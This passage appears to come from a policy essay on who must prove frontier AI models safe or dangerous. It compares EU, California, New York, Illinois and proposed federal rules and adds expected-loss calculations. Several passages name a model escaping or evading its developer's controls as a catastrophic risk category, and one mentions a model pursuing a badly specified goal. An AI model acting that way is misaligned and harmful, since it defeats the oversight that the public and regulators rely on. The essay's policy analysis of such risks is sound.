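A safety case could also be a condition for continuing to train a model, since a model can do harm before release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. OpenAI did something similar in August when it held back its largest run until it had more evidence of alignment, but it set the conditions itself and decided when it had met them. A binding version would require the company to persuade an outside body before continuing the run.

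### European and state law

The European Union comes closest to requiring a developer to show that its risks are acceptable. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks, and a 2025 code of practice explains how their developers can comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must meet the Act's requirements another way. Signatories agree to keep developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must state their criteria beforehand, allow a safety margin for the limits of their tests, and report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office.

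The developer therefore has the burden of proof, and doubt should count against release. But the developer also proposes the criteria and is the first to judge whether they are met, so the protection depends on the AI Office's willingness to challenge a weak argument. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to fine developers, and the European Commission can ask them to restrict or withdraw a model.

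California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires much less. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessment before releasing a new frontier model. It must report serious safety incidents to the state and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including for false statements about catastrophic risk.

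A developer can comply with California's SB 53 without showing that its plan would work. If the plan says the company will weigh the evidence and decide, the company complies by doing so, and it can release the model while the danger is still in dispute. The law does make it harder to abandon a promise quietly, which is useful now that companies are rewriting their policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company handles its duties under California and EU law.

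New York's legislature passed a stronger rule in 2025. Its version of the RAISE Act would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the bill close to California's law. The Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

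Illinois has added outside audits, but how much they help depends on what the auditor has to assess. Checking whether a company followed its own plan can reveal broken promises, but a company that followed a bad plan could still pass. Audits would offer more protection if the auditor had to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable, but that would require evidence about extreme outcomes that may not be available.

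### Where a catastrophe begins

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. OpenAI's policy sets a much higher threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

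Such thresholds set the minimum damage that counts as a catastrophe, but they don't measure how much worse the damage could be. Suppose two models each have a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The first has a tail exponent of 1.5 above that point, so its average catastrophe costs $3 billion. The second has an exponent of 0.8, so its average catastrophe costs about $46 billion, even if we cap each loss at $100 trillion. The two models have the same chance of catastrophe as the law defines it, but the second adds about fifteen times as much to the expected loss.

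A low damage threshold makes sense for a duty to report, because smaller disasters are more common and may give warning of larger ones. It is less useful for deciding how strong the evidence must be before a government can stop a model. A government that feared a $1.1 billion accident could reasonably wait for good evidence, but the same delay might be a serious mistake if the loss could reach $100 trillion.

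Feakins and colleagues point out that a model pursuing a badly specified goal has the same underlying fault whether it causes a minor error or a disaster. If developers study the fault only when they can foresee billions of dollars in damage, they may ignore the smaller failures that would have revealed it.

### Who can stop a model

No U.S. federal statute sets safety requirements for frontier models in general, though several proposals would. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. The bill furthest along is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November.

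The Act would require frontier developers to publish plans for managing severe risks and submit to review by independent organisations licensed by the government. According to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, both the companies and the reviewers would have to meet a standard of "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". The government could revoke a reviewer's licence if its work proved unreliable. That check is weak for rare disasters, because a reviewer who overlooked a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year would still have a 99% chance of going ten years without it happening.

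The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains. Fathom wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Without them, the government would have few ways to act if a reviewer found a company's safeguards inadequate.

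Anthropic began circulating a weaker alternative among lawmakers in October. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* relays details from Politico, which obtained the text. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model evading its developer's controls. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could halt one independently.

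Independent evaluators would periodically assess companies and their models, and report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, but an evaluator who wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

The draft bill looks partly like a response to Anthropic's experience. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Lawfare reports that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. They stayed suspended for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Customers who posed no danger lost access before a court examined the government's reasons.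 Under the bill, a model would stay in use until a judge agreed to suspend it.

Judicial approval would protect developers from arbitrary or politically motivated orders. It could be quick in an emergency, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. The standard of proof matters more. As in the benzene case, the result could depend on whether the government must show that the danger is real or that the damage is more likely than not. If an evaluator thought there was a 20% chance that a model would soon escape and cause $10 trillion in damage, the government should win under the first test but would lose under the second, despite an expected loss of $2 trillion.

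The word "imminent" would exclude other risks. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 trillion in damage has an expected loss of $100 billion a year, but the disaster may never look imminent. The government could stop a model that was about to cause $1.1 billion in damage, but not the first model, which is far more dangerous. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness, although it would let the commerce secretary act without going to court first.

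Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, including rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In June the company had published a policy framework that called for any override of state law to be "surgical", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The company also wrote that states should keep their full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. People now disagree about whether the draft is strong enough. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as being on the defensive.

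Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further and have announced plans for a permanent ban on developing superintelligent AI. The ban would remove the burden of proof, because no evidence of safety would allow a developer to proceed.

The table compares the main arrangements, including the two federal proposals.

| Arrangement | Who must show what | To whom | Standard | If the question stays open |
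|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy before February 2026 | Anthropic, that a model lacks a dangerous capability | Its own leaders | Able to rule the capability out | Stronger safeguards apply |
| OpenAI's policy | OpenAI, that its safeguards are adequate for a dangerous model | Its own leaders | Risk "sufficiently minimized" | OpenAI should hold the model back |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Anthropic, how large it thinks the risk is and why it is proceeding | The public | No fixed level of risk | Anthropic may proceed |
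| EU code of practice | The developer, that systemic risks are acceptable | The AI Office | The developer's stated criteria, with a safety margin | The developer should not proceed |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | The developer, that it has a safety plan and follows it | The public and the state, plus auditors in Illinois | Compliance with its own plan | The developer may release the model |
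| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | The developer, that it has reduced catastrophic risk adequately | Licensed reviewers | "Adequate mitigation" | The model can usually stay in use |
| FRONTIER Act, suspension | The commerce secretary, that catastrophe is imminent | No court beforehand | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | The model stays in use |
| Anthropic's draft bill, suspension | The government, that a listed danger is imminent | A federal judge | Foreseeable and imminent danger above the threshold | The model stays in use |

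### Acting on incomplete evidence

Researchers who want stronger AI policy disagree about how much evidence a government should have before it restricts developers. Rishi Bommasani and nineteen co-authors argued in *Science* in 2025 that AI policy should follow the best available evidence and help produce more of it. They recommended measures that don't require agreement about the probability of catastrophe: governments should encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers who look for flaws.

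In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned that a high standard of evidence can lead governments to neglect some risks. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. Researchers also find it easier to study harms that have already happened or are simple to measure, so evidence is likely to be thinnest for new and diffuse dangers. Casper and his co-authors compared calls to wait for more evidence with the tobacco industry's long campaign to delay regulation by casting doubt on the harms of smoking.

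The comparison with tobacco shows that an industry can exploit a demand for proof, but it doesn't show how often feared harms are real. Smoking is a memorable case because the critics were right. A fair test would also count feared technologies that turned out to be safe, though people still disagree about some of those, such as genetically modified crops.

The two groups are closer on policy than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and his co-authors proposed fifteen regulatory goals that would produce evidence, including outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Much of this overlaps with the *Science* recommendations and with SB 53. The harder disagreement is over costly restrictions, which a government has to decide on before the evidence arrives.

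That decision depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let $p$ be the chance that a model has a dangerous capability, $C$ the cost of a safeguard, and $H$ the harm that the safeguard would prevent on average if the capability were present. The safeguard is worth adopting if

$$p > \frac{C}{H}$$

Suppose a model with the capability has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe above the $1 billion threshold, and a $200 million safeguard would prevent it. If the average catastrophe costs $3 billion, as with the tail exponent of 1.5, then the expected harm $H$ is $300 million. The safeguard is worth adopting only if the capability is at least 67% likely to be present, which is stricter than the ordinary civil standard of proof. If the average catastrophe costs $46 billion, as with the exponent of 0.8, then $H$ is $4.6 billion and a 4.3% chance is enough. A developer would then have to nearly rule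 out the capability before forgoing the safeguard.

The right standard of proof therefore depends on the part of the tail that the statutory thresholds leave out and on the measure the government wants to take. A general halt to training that cost $100 billion would not be worth adopting for this one model under either exponent, even if the model were certain to have the capability.

A false alarm can lead to deaths or financial losses as well as inconvenience. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including work by people who defend computer systems. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found two unknown flaws in widely used browser software, which the company is reporting to the software's maintainers. If defenders had to wait a year for similar help, criminals might find such flaws first. Limiting Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to vetted defenders reduces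 the harm from false alarms without giving everyone the same help, but the developer then has to show that its vetting works.
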